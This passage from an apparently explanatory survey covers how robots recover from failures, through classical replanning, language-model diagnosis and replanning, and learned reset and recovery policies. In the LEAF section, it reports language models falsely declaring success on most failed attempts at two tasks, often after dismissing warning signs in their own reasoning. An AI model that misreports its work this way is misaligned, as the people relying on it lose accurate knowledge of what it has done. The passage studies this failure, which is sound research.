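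| Back up | The robot is too close to an obstacle to turn | Someone is standing behind a robot with no rear sensors |

Nav2 checks its local costmap for collisions before it spins the robot or backs it up. But it has usually just cleared that map, so the check covers only what the sensors have detected since then. A robot without rear sensors may back into an obstacle that was on its map a few seconds earlier.

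These steps don't depend on why the robot got stuck, so they are easy to use on almost any robot, but they can't fix every problem. *Tuning ROS 2 for Energy-Efficient Navigation* (2026) compares 20 costmap configurations over 20 runs each. One configuration reached the goal in every run but needed many recoveries, while another triggered none and reached the goal in only 60% of runs, so choosing between them by recovery count alone would have meant choosing the less reliable one.

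Updating the map instead of clearing it can help a robot recover. *Adaptive Cost-Map-based Path Planning in Partially Unknown Environments with Movable Obstacles* (2025) describes a simulated robot that pushes light obstacles out of its way. When it stalled against an immovable one in a corridor, it marked the obstacle as impassable, backed up and found a route past it by pushing something else aside. If the robot had cleared its map, it might have pushed the same obstacle again.

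### A planner that ignores chance

Planners that consider the odds of an action failing have to account for many possible futures, and the number of these grows very quickly. In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) describe a program that avoids this problem by ignoring the odds. It plans as if it could predict what each action will do. When something else happens, it plans again from the new state.

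FF-Replan has two versions. The earlier version, which won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004, assumes that every action will have its most likely result. The later version treats each possible result as a separate action that the planner can choose. In its developers' own tests, the later version reached the goal in all 30 trials of each of the competition's 14 block-stacking and parcel-delivery problems. A dropped block or a wrong turn does little harm in these problems because the planner can always try again.

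It did much worse when a mistake could not be undone. In one problem, a car could take a route with spare tyres along the way or one without. A flat tyre with no spare ended the trial. Both versions reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while another planner reached it in all 30.

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when this happens. As the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) explains, there must be more than one way to the goal, the planner's choice must affect which one it takes, and one choice must carry a higher risk of an avoidable dead end.

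Thiébaux and Little's *Climber* describes a test problem in which a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it takes one action and has a 40% chance of death. Calling for someone to put the ladder back and then climbing down takes two actions and always works. A planner that ignores probabilities and prefers short plans will choose to climb down without the ladder. A robot with such a planner would likewise tend not to call a remote operator, because the call adds a step.

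For example, a delivery robot might be able to reach a door in two steps over a steep ramp or in five steps along a corridor. The corridor always works. The ramp works 70% of the time, but otherwise the robot tips over and can't get up. One version of FF-Replan leaves the fall out of its model, and the other includes it but plans as if the robot will stay upright, so both choose the ramp. Replanning can't help once the robot has tipped over, so about 30 robots in every 100 never reach the door.

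The ramp would be a good choice if a failed attempt only put the robot back at the start. The robot would then need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts on average, which comes to 2.9 steps. Replanning would take two fewer steps than the corridor, and the only change is that the robot can undo the failure.

One remedy is to give each result a penalty of −log p, where p is its probability, so that less likely results get larger penalties. The ramp's penalty is then 0.36 and the corridor's is 0, so the planner chooses the corridor. But this method scores only one chain of events at a time. A third route with two equally likely outcomes, both leading to the door, would always work, yet the planner would score it as 50% and rank it below the ramp.

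Yoon and colleagues acknowledge the weakness. They also simulated each possible first action many times, using FF-Replan for the later steps, which clearly improved results on a problem with exploding blocks. Planners that reason about probability aren't automatically better than FF-Replan. On the 2004 version of that problem, the two versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 trials, and every other planner failed all 30.

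### What a new plan depends on

Replanning works only if the robot knows its current state, has a correct model of its actions, can undo the failure and has enough time to compute a new plan.

If a robot misjudges where it is or what is around it, trying to recover can be worse than doing nothing. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes a vehicle that follows a line on the ground. When it loses the line, it spins to look for it, and if that fails, it drives back to a stored position. It recovered from 86.6% of 119 losses, typically in about three seconds. But in some of the failures, its position estimate had drifted, and it drove farther from the line. The Cruise car had a similar problem when it pulled forward, because its software had wrongly located the pedestrian beside the car.

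A plan can also be valid in the planner's model and still fail because the model oversimplifies the robot's actions. In simulated search missions in *EvoPlan* (2026), every plan passed a check against the planner's model. In the missions that failed, Nav2 aborted between 4 and 10 of the planned moves because the robot couldn't carry them out from where it stood. The model also needs to include dead ends, so either an engineer has to describe them or the robot has to learn to recognise which actions it can't undo.

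Nav2 can work out a new route in well under a second, but each recovery in one of the *EvoPlan* missions took 50 to 80 seconds because a language model did the planning. Some robots don't have that long. A walking robot that trips hits the floor in about a second, so it needs a response ready before it falls.

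## Let a language model diagnose the failure and replan

Roboticists increasingly use language models for replanning because a conventional planner can work only with the facts and actions an engineer has described. Suppose a robot can't put a mug into a coffee machine because someone has left a cup in it. If the planner has no way to represent a machine that is already full, it will produce the same plan again. A language model, trained on vast amounts of text and often images, can suggest that the cup is in the way and that the robot should move it first, even if nobody listed that cause in advance.

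Some of these models also write the code that moves the arm or choose the arm's positions directly, so they can change how the robot grasps an object as well as the order of its steps.

### Report, explain, act, check

After each action, the robot's software describes the outcome to the model, in words or images, and prompts it to identify the cause of any failure and generate the next action. The robot carries out that action, the software checks the result, and the cycle repeats.

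*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version built at Google, which did not ask the language model what had caused a failure. The model divided an instruction into skills the robot already had, such as picking up a named object. After each skill, one program added a line to the model's prompt about whether the skill had worked, and another listed the objects in view. The system was tested on a real arm with small random errors added to its movements. A planner that received only one list of objects, at the start, completed 20% of stacking and sorting runs. It completed 90% with both kinds of report after every step, and about 40% with either kind alone.

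The method was also tested on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where people sometimes interfered to make a skill fail. Success over 120 runs rose from 30.8% to 60.4%, although a person supplied the list of objects. False reports of failure caused needless retries, and false reports of success left the planner working from an incorrect description of the scene.

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) added a step for diagnosing the cause of a failure. Its software turns camera images, sound and the state of the gripper into a written timeline. A language model checks the timeline at the end of each subgoal (an intermediate goal, such as filling a pot). At the first subgoal the robot has missed, the model looks back through the timeline for an explanation. In one example, a robot tries to put a pot on the stove at 44 seconds, but its gripper is empty. The timeline records the sound of something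 dropping at 36 seconds, so the model concludes that the pot fell on the way.

In simulation, the robot corrected 79.1% of failures in carrying out a plan when the planner received an explanation of the cause, and 41.9% when it didn't. In the blocked coffee machine test, the planner repeated its original plan when it had no explanation. But the simulator identified every object correctly, and on a real arm Liu and colleagues tested only the explanations. Human judges accepted 68.8% of those for failures in carrying out a plan. The method was also weaker on faults in the movement itself, which the timeline describes in little detail.

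Newer models can examine the images directly, but they still need information about what the robot was meant to do. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) prompts the model to compare the images with the robot's code because "vision alone misses intent". The model can then check whether the gripper closed at the spot specified in the code.

Designers also have to decide how often to replan. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that most systems replan either after every action or only after one has failed, and that few papers justify their choice. Replanning after every action is slow, while replanning only after a failure depends on detecting the failure.

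*ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which a small network checks progress after every action and calls the language model for a correction only if something contradicts the subgoal. If the subgoal is to heat a mug, for example, a record of the mug as cooled triggers a correction, but a missing temperature doesn't. In a text-based household simulation, a language model that judged its own progress moved on too early in 16% of subgoals, compared with none when the separate check was used. A real two-armed robot using ProLoop completed 18 of 20 breakfast and tidying trials, but that figure doesn't separate recoveries from trials that went smoothly.

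### Rewriting the robot's code

If a robot's grasping skill closes the gripper too high, choosing the same skill again won't help much. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model rewrite the skill. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, writes a short program that controls a simulated arm for 50 steps. It then receives new camera images, the old code and the positions of the objects, and writes the next version. In one run, the gripper closed above a packet of chocolate pudding and missed it. The model wrote in a comment in the new code that the hand hadn't been low enough, and the arm then went lower and lifted the packet.

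The arm completed 35.1% of 57 tasks with this method, and 3.5% when the model wrote code only once, at the start. That gap may overstate the benefit of replanning. The standard prompt calls for code that covers only the next phase of the task, so if the single-shot version used the same prompt, the model wasn't told to write code for the whole task.

The gripper missed in 55 of the episodes that Naouali and colleagues analysed, and the arm later lifted the object in 15 of them (27.3%), a lower recovery rate than one might expect from the tenfold gain. The recovery typically came three rewrites after the miss. In the other 40 episodes, the arm never got hold of the object and sometimes knocked it further away. The simulator also supplied the exact position of every object, which a real robot would have to estimate.

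A newer model does better without writing a program for each phase. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs from 12 sets of robot tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra commanded the robot's movements directly. The model corrected 38.9% of its failed actions within ten further actions and 57.7% by the end of the run. About half of its successful runs included at least one failed action. These figures count actions, while VLCP's count episodes, so they don't show how much of the improvement is due to the model. GPT-6 Astra also judged the runs, although human annotators who reviewed a sample ended up agreeing with more than 90% of its verdicts.

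### LEAF and its hidden traps

A second attempt may fix a missed grasp even if the model has learned nothing from the first. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents 40 simulated tasks in which the obvious approach keeps failing until the robot changes it. For example, a key may turn only anticlockwise, so turning it clockwise with more force won't help.

Of the 40 tasks, 34 have a single trap and six combine several. Each task has three versions, for 120 in all. In tests of every version, a script with information about the trap could complete the task and a standard script failed. The model commands a robot arm and receives images from two cameras. It gets up to three attempts, and it isn't told whether an attempt has succeeded until it declares the attempt finished or runs out of time.

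The table gives success on the first attempt for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the two leading models.

| Kind of trap | Example | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted movements | The hand always stops slightly to one side of its target | 89% | 100% |
| Disturbed objects | Lifting the ketchup knocks a box off the tray | 70% | 67% |
| Blocked approach | A card lying flat is too thin to grip | 92% | 75% |
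| Misleading shape | A clear lid covers a box | 20% | 20% |
| Misleading physics | A hidden weight tips a card off its shelf | 33% | 33% |
| Several traps | A thin card must go on a tray that turns when pushed | 28% | 22% |
| All tasks | | 50.0% | 47.5% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 86.7% of the 120 cases within three attempts, and Opus 5.5 in 82.5%. Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 26.7% on the first attempt and 54.2% within three. The weakest model, GPT-5.6-Sol, reached 20.0% within three.

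The first-attempt figure better indicates what a robot could do alone, because in 34 of the tasks the simulator put everything back in place before a retry. In a kitchen, a person would have to do that. First attempts also include many recoveries. GPT-6 Astra made at least one error in 52 of its 60 first-attempt successes.

Xie and colleagues also used recordings of successful runs to train four smaller networks that output movements directly. The best succeeded in 5 of 31 first attempts on new versions of the tasks. When they added recordings labelled as failures to the training data for two of the networks, both did worse.

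### Finding the cause is harder than fixing it

To separate diagnosis from repair, Xie and colleagues took failed first attempts from eight of the tasks with misleading shapes or physics. They gave a fresh copy of the same model the record of the attempt and one retry. Each row of the table adds to the information the model received in the row above.

| Information given to the model | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
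|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| How far the result was from the goal | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| The hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| A repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Opus 5.5 could nearly always carry out a repair once told the cause, so diagnosis was its main weakness. GPT-6 Astra gained about as much from learning the size of its error as from learning the cause. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse when given a ready-made repair, possibly because it followed the instructions too rigidly when the arm drifted off course. Each model had only 14 to 18 failed cases, each run twice, so small differences between the rows mean little.

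The clear-lid task shows how a diagnosis can go wrong. The robot has to put two blue cubes into a blue box, but a nearly invisible lid covers the box. In one retry, Opus 5.5 lowered a cube and the hand stopped about 1.6 centimetres too high. The model attributed this to the cube hitting the front wall of the box, moved the cube inwards and met the same resistance. It then concluded that the cube was on the floor of the box. Four models made 36 attempts in total and never removed the lid.

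Another copy of Opus 5.5, which had been told the cause of the failure, closed the empty gripper and pressed down slowly to find the lid. It pushed the lid off by its edge and placed the cubes inside.

A dramatic failure didn't always lead to a better diagnosis. In the weighted-card task, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid the card out by the same end in 10 of 11 retries after seeing it tip off the shelf. They tended to adjust the speed or position of a movement when the task required a different approach.

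The models also reported success in 85% of failed attempts at the lid task and at another in which a phone doesn't fit the box it seems to fit. In 69% of the false reports by the two leading models, the model mentioned something odd in its written reasoning, such as a movement that stopped early, but dismissed it. The models rarely looked at the scene again after letting go of the last object. After a collision, dismissing a warning sign like this could be as harmful as the Cruise car's false detection of a side impact.

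The models also often undid their own work. While closing a lid, the arm might knock blocks off the marks where it had just placed them. On the 13 tasks that tracked such steps, Opus 5.5 undid some of its work in 36% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in about half. The models restored everything in at most a third of these cases. They seldom rechecked a step once they had ticked it off in their plan.

### Keeping a record and changing the approach

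A record of earlier attempts helps the model find a better approach. In the tasks that reset, GPT-6 Astra reached 86% within three attempts when it kept its history, and 62% when each retry started with no memory. The 24-point difference is a fairer measure of learning than the 86% alone, because some of those successes come from repetition.

A record of earlier attempts helps more when it includes actions and reasoning as well as images. Opus 5.5 failed its first attempt in 57 of these cases. Within two more attempts, it solved 14 of them with no record, 22 with earlier images, 29 with images and the robot's position reports, and 36 with the full history.

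Xie and colleagues turned these findings into LEAF-Lite, a set of five rules that they add to the model's instructions:

- Test an assumption with a small, reversible movement before doing something that is hard to undo.
- Look again after letting go of an object, and check every part of the goal before declaring success.
- After completing a step, recheck all the earlier ones.
- After a failed attempt, write down what happened and change a major choice, such as which object to move first.
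- Treat an unexpected stop or movement as a sign that some belief about the scene is wrong.

With these rules, GPT-6.1-Sol's success rate rose from 47.5% to 52.5% on first attempts and from 75.0% to 90.0% within three attempts. The model restored all its undone steps in 60% of cases, up from 25%, and falsely reported success less often. The first-attempt gain was only six more successes out of 120, so most of the benefit came after a reset. The researchers wrote the rules after studying failures on these same tasks. The rules are general enough to apply elsewhere, but measuring how much they help there would require testing them on new tasks.

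### Millions of tokens and minutes of waiting

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word or image that the model processes. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 4.3 million tokens per LEAF run of up to three attempts. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 23.3 million and succeeded in less than a quarter of cases, even with three attempts. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a broad study of the model's abilities as a robot controller, estimates the price at about one dollar per million tokens when the model can reuse most of its earlier input. At that rate, a LEAF run would cost about four dollars, which is expensive for moving a few cubes but may be less than the cost of sending a technician.

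The delay is harder to accept. Each rewrite in VLCP took a median of 18.8 seconds, so with about ten rewrites per episode, the robot would wait about three minutes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports nearly an hour of computation and tool use per run on a set of simulated tasks that the model almost always completed. On a harder set, with extra steps allowed for corrections, runs averaged more than three hours.

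These simulations don't count the model's thinking time against the step limit. In a real kitchen, a 19-second delay is acceptable if a cup is lying on the table, but it gives spilt tea time to spread towards a power strip. A robot that is falling, or has a person pinned, needs a response that doesn't involve a language model.

Having the language model supervise a faster network can save time. In the same study, a trained network proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra approved or changed them. Each run used 2.8 million tokens when GPT-6 Astra checked four movements at a time and 7.7 million when it checked every movement separately, with similar success rates (26% and 24%). When GPT-6 Astra only set subgoals and left the network to carry them out, token use fell to 0.4 million per run, but the success rate fell to 6%.

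### What the cameras can see and the arm can do

The study also tested GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots, including single arms, wheeled machines and a humanoid. Trials normally lasted up to an hour, an operator held an emergency stop throughout, and a person judged the result. Without demonstrations of the tasks, the model succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, 2 of 4 trials of folding cloth on one of the arms, and none of 11 trials of inserting a plug. These results are for whole trials, so they don't show how many failures the model repaired.

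In simulation, allowing the model up to ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success on one set of tasks, because it had more chances to correct its errors. Real robots can't retry as freely, since repeated contact can damage them or their surroundings. Extra attempts also don't help when a failure is irreversible. In one simulated run, GPT-6 Astra stood a fallen cup upright and started pouring again, but the liquid had already spilled onto the table.

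A model also needs evidence of what went wrong. When a single real arm tried to put a flower in a vase, its wrist camera couldn't see the vase's mouth, and the flower ended up beside the vase. On a robot with two arms, GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until its camera could see the mouth, then inserted the flower. Detecting the clear lid in LEAF required touch, and the robot could have felt for it by pressing down with an empty gripper. A model is more likely to find the cause if it has the robot collect new evidence like this than if it analyzes the same image again.

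Even when the diagnosis is correct, the robot has to be able to carry out the repair. It may be easy to tell that a plug is a millimetre out of line, for example, but correcting it takes millimetre precision. Sonnet 5.5 recovered in only 61% of LEAF retries after learning the cause, partly because it handled objects poorly. Its first grasp held the object 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5. Du and colleagues found a similar limit in GPT-6 Astra, which eventually corrected most failed grasps but only about a third of failures to align parts or to produce the intended effect through contact. Further attempts didn't close that gap.

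## Learn a policy that resets or recovers

Conventional planners and language models both struggle with repairs that depend on contact, because friction, slipping and clutter are hard to model accurately. Researchers in robot learning therefore argue that a robot should learn from experience how to recover from failures.

*RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot putting a book on a crowded shelf. The book bumps into something and starts to slip from the robot's grip. A good response is to push the book against the shelf to straighten it, then try a different spot. A planner could find that response only with a good model of the slip, and engineers can't write a rule for every such case.

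Robots can also learn recoveries that no engineer planned. In one simulation, a robot had to lift a small loaf of bread out of a bin, but its gripper hit the side whenever the bread lay too close to it. After training, the robot either turned its gripper to fit or used its fingers to push the bread away from the side before picking it up.

### Why reinforcement learning needs resets

These robots learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that is high when the task is going well, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Many algorithms also train a network, called a Q-function or critic, to estimate the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. This estimate is written Q(s, a) and usually gives later rewards less weight.

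A robot can need thousands of attempts to learn a task, and most learning algorithms assume that each attempt starts from a similar state. A simulator can restore that state instantly, but with a real robot, somebody has to put the objects back. This kind of reset is separate from the safety reset that clears an emergency stop. In *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024) describe how much work it can take to automate resets between attempts. One team training a robot hand to rotate balls put a funnel under the hand to catch the balls it dropped, and programmed a second arm to pick them up.

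Resetting after every failure also deprives the robot of practice in difficult spots. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let simulated robots carry on after a first collision during training and reset them only after a second. In an unfamiliar test environment, these robots reached their goal in 80% of runs, compared with 74% for robots that had been sent back to the start after every training collision. The extra practice made the robots better at avoiding obstacles, but the experiment doesn't show whether they could recover after hitting one, because the test runs ended at the first collision.

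### Leave No Trace

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had robots learn to undo a task while learning to do it. The method trains a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that returns the robot and its surroundings to the start. They take turns:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's Q-function estimates whether the robot could still get back to the start after that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, the robot aborts the attempt without taking the action.
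3. After an abort, or when the attempt runs out of time, the reset policy tries to restore the starting state.
4. A person restores the scene only if the reset policy has failed N times in a row.

Both policies keep learning throughout. The forward policy can therefore take only the actions in this set:

E* = {(s, a) : Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min}

If the reset policy earns a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. Suppose Q_min is 0.4 and an arm is learning to slide a cup along a table. A gentle push scores 0.9, so the arm makes it. A hard push near the edge scores 0.25 because the cup would probably fall where the arm can't reach it, so the reset policy takes over and draws the cup back. Once the reset policy gets better at retrieving cups from near the edge, the same push might score 0.5, and the arm could try it.

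Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation. An arm learning to push a puck to a target needed half as many human resets as with ordinary training and reached the same performance, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A two-legged robot learning to run on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended up running better, because it spent less time waiting at the bottom of the cliff.

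Allowing more reset attempts before calling a person further reduced interventions. With one attempt, the puck-pushing arm needed 64% fewer human resets than with ordinary training. With four attempts, it needed about 86% fewer, but its performance on the task fell by up to a quarter. An arm learns nothing while it keeps trying to retrieve a puck it can't reach.

A reset policy is useful even when nothing irreversible can happen. In one test, a robot had to swing a ball on a string up into a cup. With only a forward policy and no resets, the robot kept the ball in the cup after catching it, because that earned the most reward, so it never learned to catch the ball reliably from below. The reset policy tipped the ball out, which gave the forward policy more practice.

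The two policies can swap roles. To teach a robot to insert a peg, Eysenbach and colleagues started with the peg in its hole and made insertion the reset task. The forward policy pulled the peg out, and the threshold stopped it before the peg was too far away for the reset policy to return it. As the reset policy improved, it practised from farther away. A robot that started with the peg outside the hole never learned to insert it.

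The method treats all human resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. A real robot would also need a way to check that it had restored the scene, whereas a simulator provides this information exactly.

### Recovery RL

Returning all the way to the start is often unnecessary. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained robots to retreat only as far as a nearby safe state when they were about to break a rule, such as by hitting a wall or knocking over a block. A task policy controls the robot until a critic estimates that the danger is too high, and then a recovery policy takes over. The critic estimates the discounted chance of a violation:

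Q_risk(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c(s) is 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over what might happen next. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later violations count less.

One test used a γ of 0.8 and a limit of 0.3. If a collision is certain in six steps, the estimate is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, and the task policy stays in control. One step later, the estimate is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which exceeds the limit, so the recovery policy takes over. A 50% chance of a collision in two steps gives an estimate of 0.32, which also exceeds the limit. A larger γ makes the robot react earlier, but if γ is too large, safe and dangerous states get similar estimates.

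The critic needs examples of violations before it can predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded these in advance, for instance by deliberately steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. For a simulated task of lifting one block without toppling its neighbours, the recordings contained 20,000 steps, of which 363 were violations. The method still worked well with only 1,000 steps, but did much worse with no recordings.

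The recovery policy learns actions that lower the estimated risk. Whenever the recovery policy steps in, the algorithm trains the task policy as though its own proposed action had produced the result. Otherwise the task policy could keep proposing the same dangerous action without learning its consequences. In tests without this correction, the robot rarely lifted the block.

The Recovery RL paper scored each method by dividing its successes during training by its safety violations. Recovery RL scored between 2 and 20 times higher than the next best method across six simulated tasks. It also scored about three times higher in a test with a real surgical research robot, which had to move the tip of its arm to within two millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles. The robot test compared it with only two alternatives and ran each method three times.

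The remaining violations had different causes in simulation and on the real robot. In the simulated block task, the recovery policy was already in control during more than 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger, but perhaps too late for the robot to avoid it. On the real robot, the recovery policy was never in control during a violation, because the critic's estimate had stayed below the limit each time.

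### Returning to any state that works

After a failure, a robot only has to reach a state from which its usual method works again. For example, if a cup slips in the hand just before it reaches the shelf, the arm can tighten its grip and continue without putting the cup back on the table. RecoveryChaining trains robots to find such states.

The robot starts with a fixed series of ordinary controllers, such as one to pick up a box, one to move it and one to place it. A failure detector stops the robot when, for example, the force on its gripper gets too high, and a recovery policy takes over. At each step, this policy either makes a small movement, such as two centimetres to the left, or hands control to one of the ordinary controllers.

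During training, the simulator tests each handover by running the chosen controller and all the later ones. The recovery policy receives a reward of 1 if these controllers complete the task and 0 if they don't. From these rewards, it learns where each controller works and how to get there, so engineers don't have to specify a state to return to.

Vats and colleagues compared this with a more common method, which first uses recordings of the ordinary controllers to estimate which states they work from, then trains the robot to reach those states. The table shows the share of simulated runs that succeeded.

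| Task | Ordinary controllers only | With recovery to states estimated from recordings | With RecoveryChaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move bread between bins | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| Put a box on a shelf | 51% | 56% | 83% |
| Put a box on a cluttered shelf | 38% | 43% | 57% |

The recovery policy acts only after a failure, so these figures imply that RecoveryChaining rescued about two thirds of failed runs in the first two tasks and just under a third on the cluttered shelf.

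Part of its advantage came from using the controllers in new ways. When a collision had tilted the box in the gripper, the robot sometimes moved deep into the shelf before starting the placing controller, which then pressed the box against the back wall and straightened it. The recordings contained no examples of this, because the engineers had designed that controller to start outside the shelf. But the robot couldn't measure the tilt, and it failed when the box had tilted too far.

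The researchers then moved the policy to a real arm without further training and caused failures by giving the arm the wrong shelf position. It recovered in 14 of 15 trials, including 9 of 10 with a mustard bottle and a can that it had never handled in simulation. This shows that a recovery learned in simulation can work on a real robot, but the trials covered only one cause of failure.

### Practising with fewer human resets

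Some researchers avoid training a separate reset policy by choosing tasks that undo one another. Once a robot has put a cube in a bowl, it can practise taking the cube out. Yang and colleagues point out that this requires choosing the tasks carefully, since each has to leave the scene ready for another. MEDAL, a method from 2022, keeps the reset policy but trains it to return to states that appear in human demonstrations of the task. The robot can then practise from partway through the task as well as from the start.

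Without regular resets, a robot may also spend much of its time exploring places irrelevant to the task. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by regularly sending simulated robots back towards starting states and goals. Their method outperformed earlier reset-free methods on seven of eight tasks, and needed neither demonstrations nor a reward supplied by the environment.

It is impractical for a real robot to spend weeks learning its first useful reset. *Don't Start From Scratch* (Walke, Yang and colleagues, 2022) therefore first trained a robot arm on recordings of other pick-and-place tasks, so that it had some chance of both doing and undoing a new task from the beginning. In one task, a person restored the scene only once every 400 steps, or about 20 attempts.

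After nine hours and 600 trials, the arm's success at putting a toy tiger in a drawer rose from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10. A person usually had to step in once every 20 to 30 trials, or about 20 to 30 times in total. In another task, the arm had to take a ring off a peg before it could practise putting it back on. It learned to shift the ring first so that the peg no longer blocked its grip, which it hadn't done after training on the recordings alone. The new tasks were similar to the recorded ones, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a very different skill.

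In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether robots should learn to reset at all. A robot that could restore any scene would already have many of the skills it was trying to learn, and retrieving an object from an awkward place can be harder than the original task. Their system, FIND, leaves the scene as it is and chooses another task possible from there.

FIND has eight tasks in four pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model uses a camera image to work out which of them are feasible. The system then chooses among these at random, with a weight for each task of

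w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the recent success rate and ε is a small minimum that keeps well-practised tasks in rotation. If three tasks are feasible and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 50% and 40% of the time, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and it chooses them with probabilities of about 8%, 42% and 50%. After the attempt, the language model compares images from before and after to judge whether it succeeded. A small network uses these verdicts to learn corrections to the movements of π0.5, the vision-language-action model that controls the arm.

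Average success over five runs rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people. In one six-hour run with 456 attempts, a person had to intervene 30 times. In 21 of these cases an object had landed in an awkward position, in seven objects had become hard to separate, and in two an object was out of reach. That is about one intervention per 15 attempts, no better than the rate in Walke and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments, however, used different tasks and mostly reset the scene on a schedule.

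FIND's approach suits practice better than everyday work. If someone asks a robot to put a cup on a shelf and it drops the cup, switching to opening a drawer does little to help them.

### Adapting to physical damage

If a leg or motor breaks, the robot has to find another way to move, because restoring the scene doesn't help. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues had a six-legged robot do this by trial and error. They first simulated millions of movements of the intact robot and stored about 13,000 good gaits in a map, arranged by how much of the time each leg touches the ground.

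When the damaged robot slows down, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it and measures its speed. It then updates the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones. For example, if the middle left leg is missing and a gait that relies on it fails, the robot also lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg. The robot stops searching when it finds a gait whose measured speed is more than 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

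Cully and colleagues damaged a walking robot by shortening one leg, cutting power to it, or removing one or two legs. With its standard gait, the robot slowed from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. It usually found a new gait in about a minute, after eight trials, and the new gaits reached typical speeds of between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second. They also tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage, and it adapted in less than two minutes.

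The robot doesn't have to work out what is broken, which is an advantage because diagnosis requires extra sensors and may be wrong. But it must measure how well it is moving, and it needs enough spare limbs or joints to move in other ways. Adaptation also can't fix computing and network faults, which were the most common kind in *Learning from Fleet Experience*.

Trying out new gaits can be dangerous next to a wall or a staircase. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) had robots learn on the way to their destination, so nobody had to carry them back between trials. The robot plans a route using a map of the obstacles and its predictions for each stored movement. It carries out the first movement, corrects its predictions and plans again. It also allows for uncertainty, so it can avoid a movement that might take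 it into a wall.

One test of this method used a simulated wheeled robot whose right wheel turned at half the commanded speed. With learning, the robot took about 22 movements to reach each target, compared with 32 when it replanned without learning and 14 before the damage. A real six-legged robot also recovered most of its ability to walk and completed its task without help. But it had a map of its surroundings and a motion-capture system to track its position, and neither is likely to be available in a collapsed building.

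### Estimates for states the robot has never visited

The main objection to learned recovery is that the robot has to learn its estimate of what it can undo, so the estimate is least reliable in the unfamiliar states that failures often lead to. Data on irreversible states is especially scarce on real robots, because collecting each example may break an object or require human help. If a robot has practised only with plastic cups, its Q-function may give a high score to dropping a glass one.

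Eysenbach and colleagues accept that a robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Fang and colleagues likewise found that people mainly had to intervene when objects ended up in positions that the training data covered poorly.

One response is to train several Q-functions from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. For example, if five networks score a push at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.4, a robot that uses the average of 0.62 goes ahead. A more cautious robot uses the lowest score and aborts. When Eysenbach and colleagues used a single network for the puck-pushing task, the arm failed to learn and still needed many human resets. With larger groups of networks, the arm learned the task, but the choice between cautious and optimistic rules made little difference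 in the more realistic simulations. Networks trained on the same experience can also make the same mistake, so all five might give the glass cup a high score.

Training in simulation helps because a simulated arm can fail thousands of times without breaking anything. In RecoveryChaining, the simulator also checks whether the ordinary controllers can finish the task, so training doesn't depend on a learned prediction of whether they can. But the simulator has to model contact, and the difficulty of modeling contact was the reason for learning from experience in the first place. Vats and colleagues call this a major limitation. Their results with the real arm suggest that the simulation was accurate enough for rigid objects on a shelf, but cloth or liquid would be a harder test.

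In a small grid world, raising the threshold Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced human resets by 78% without slowing learning. But if the threshold is too high, the robot aborts so often that it never learns which actions are safe. A higher threshold also won't stop an unsafe action that the Q-function wrongly gives a high score. If it scores a push at 0.9 when the glass will certainly fall, even a threshold of 0.8 lets the push go ahead.

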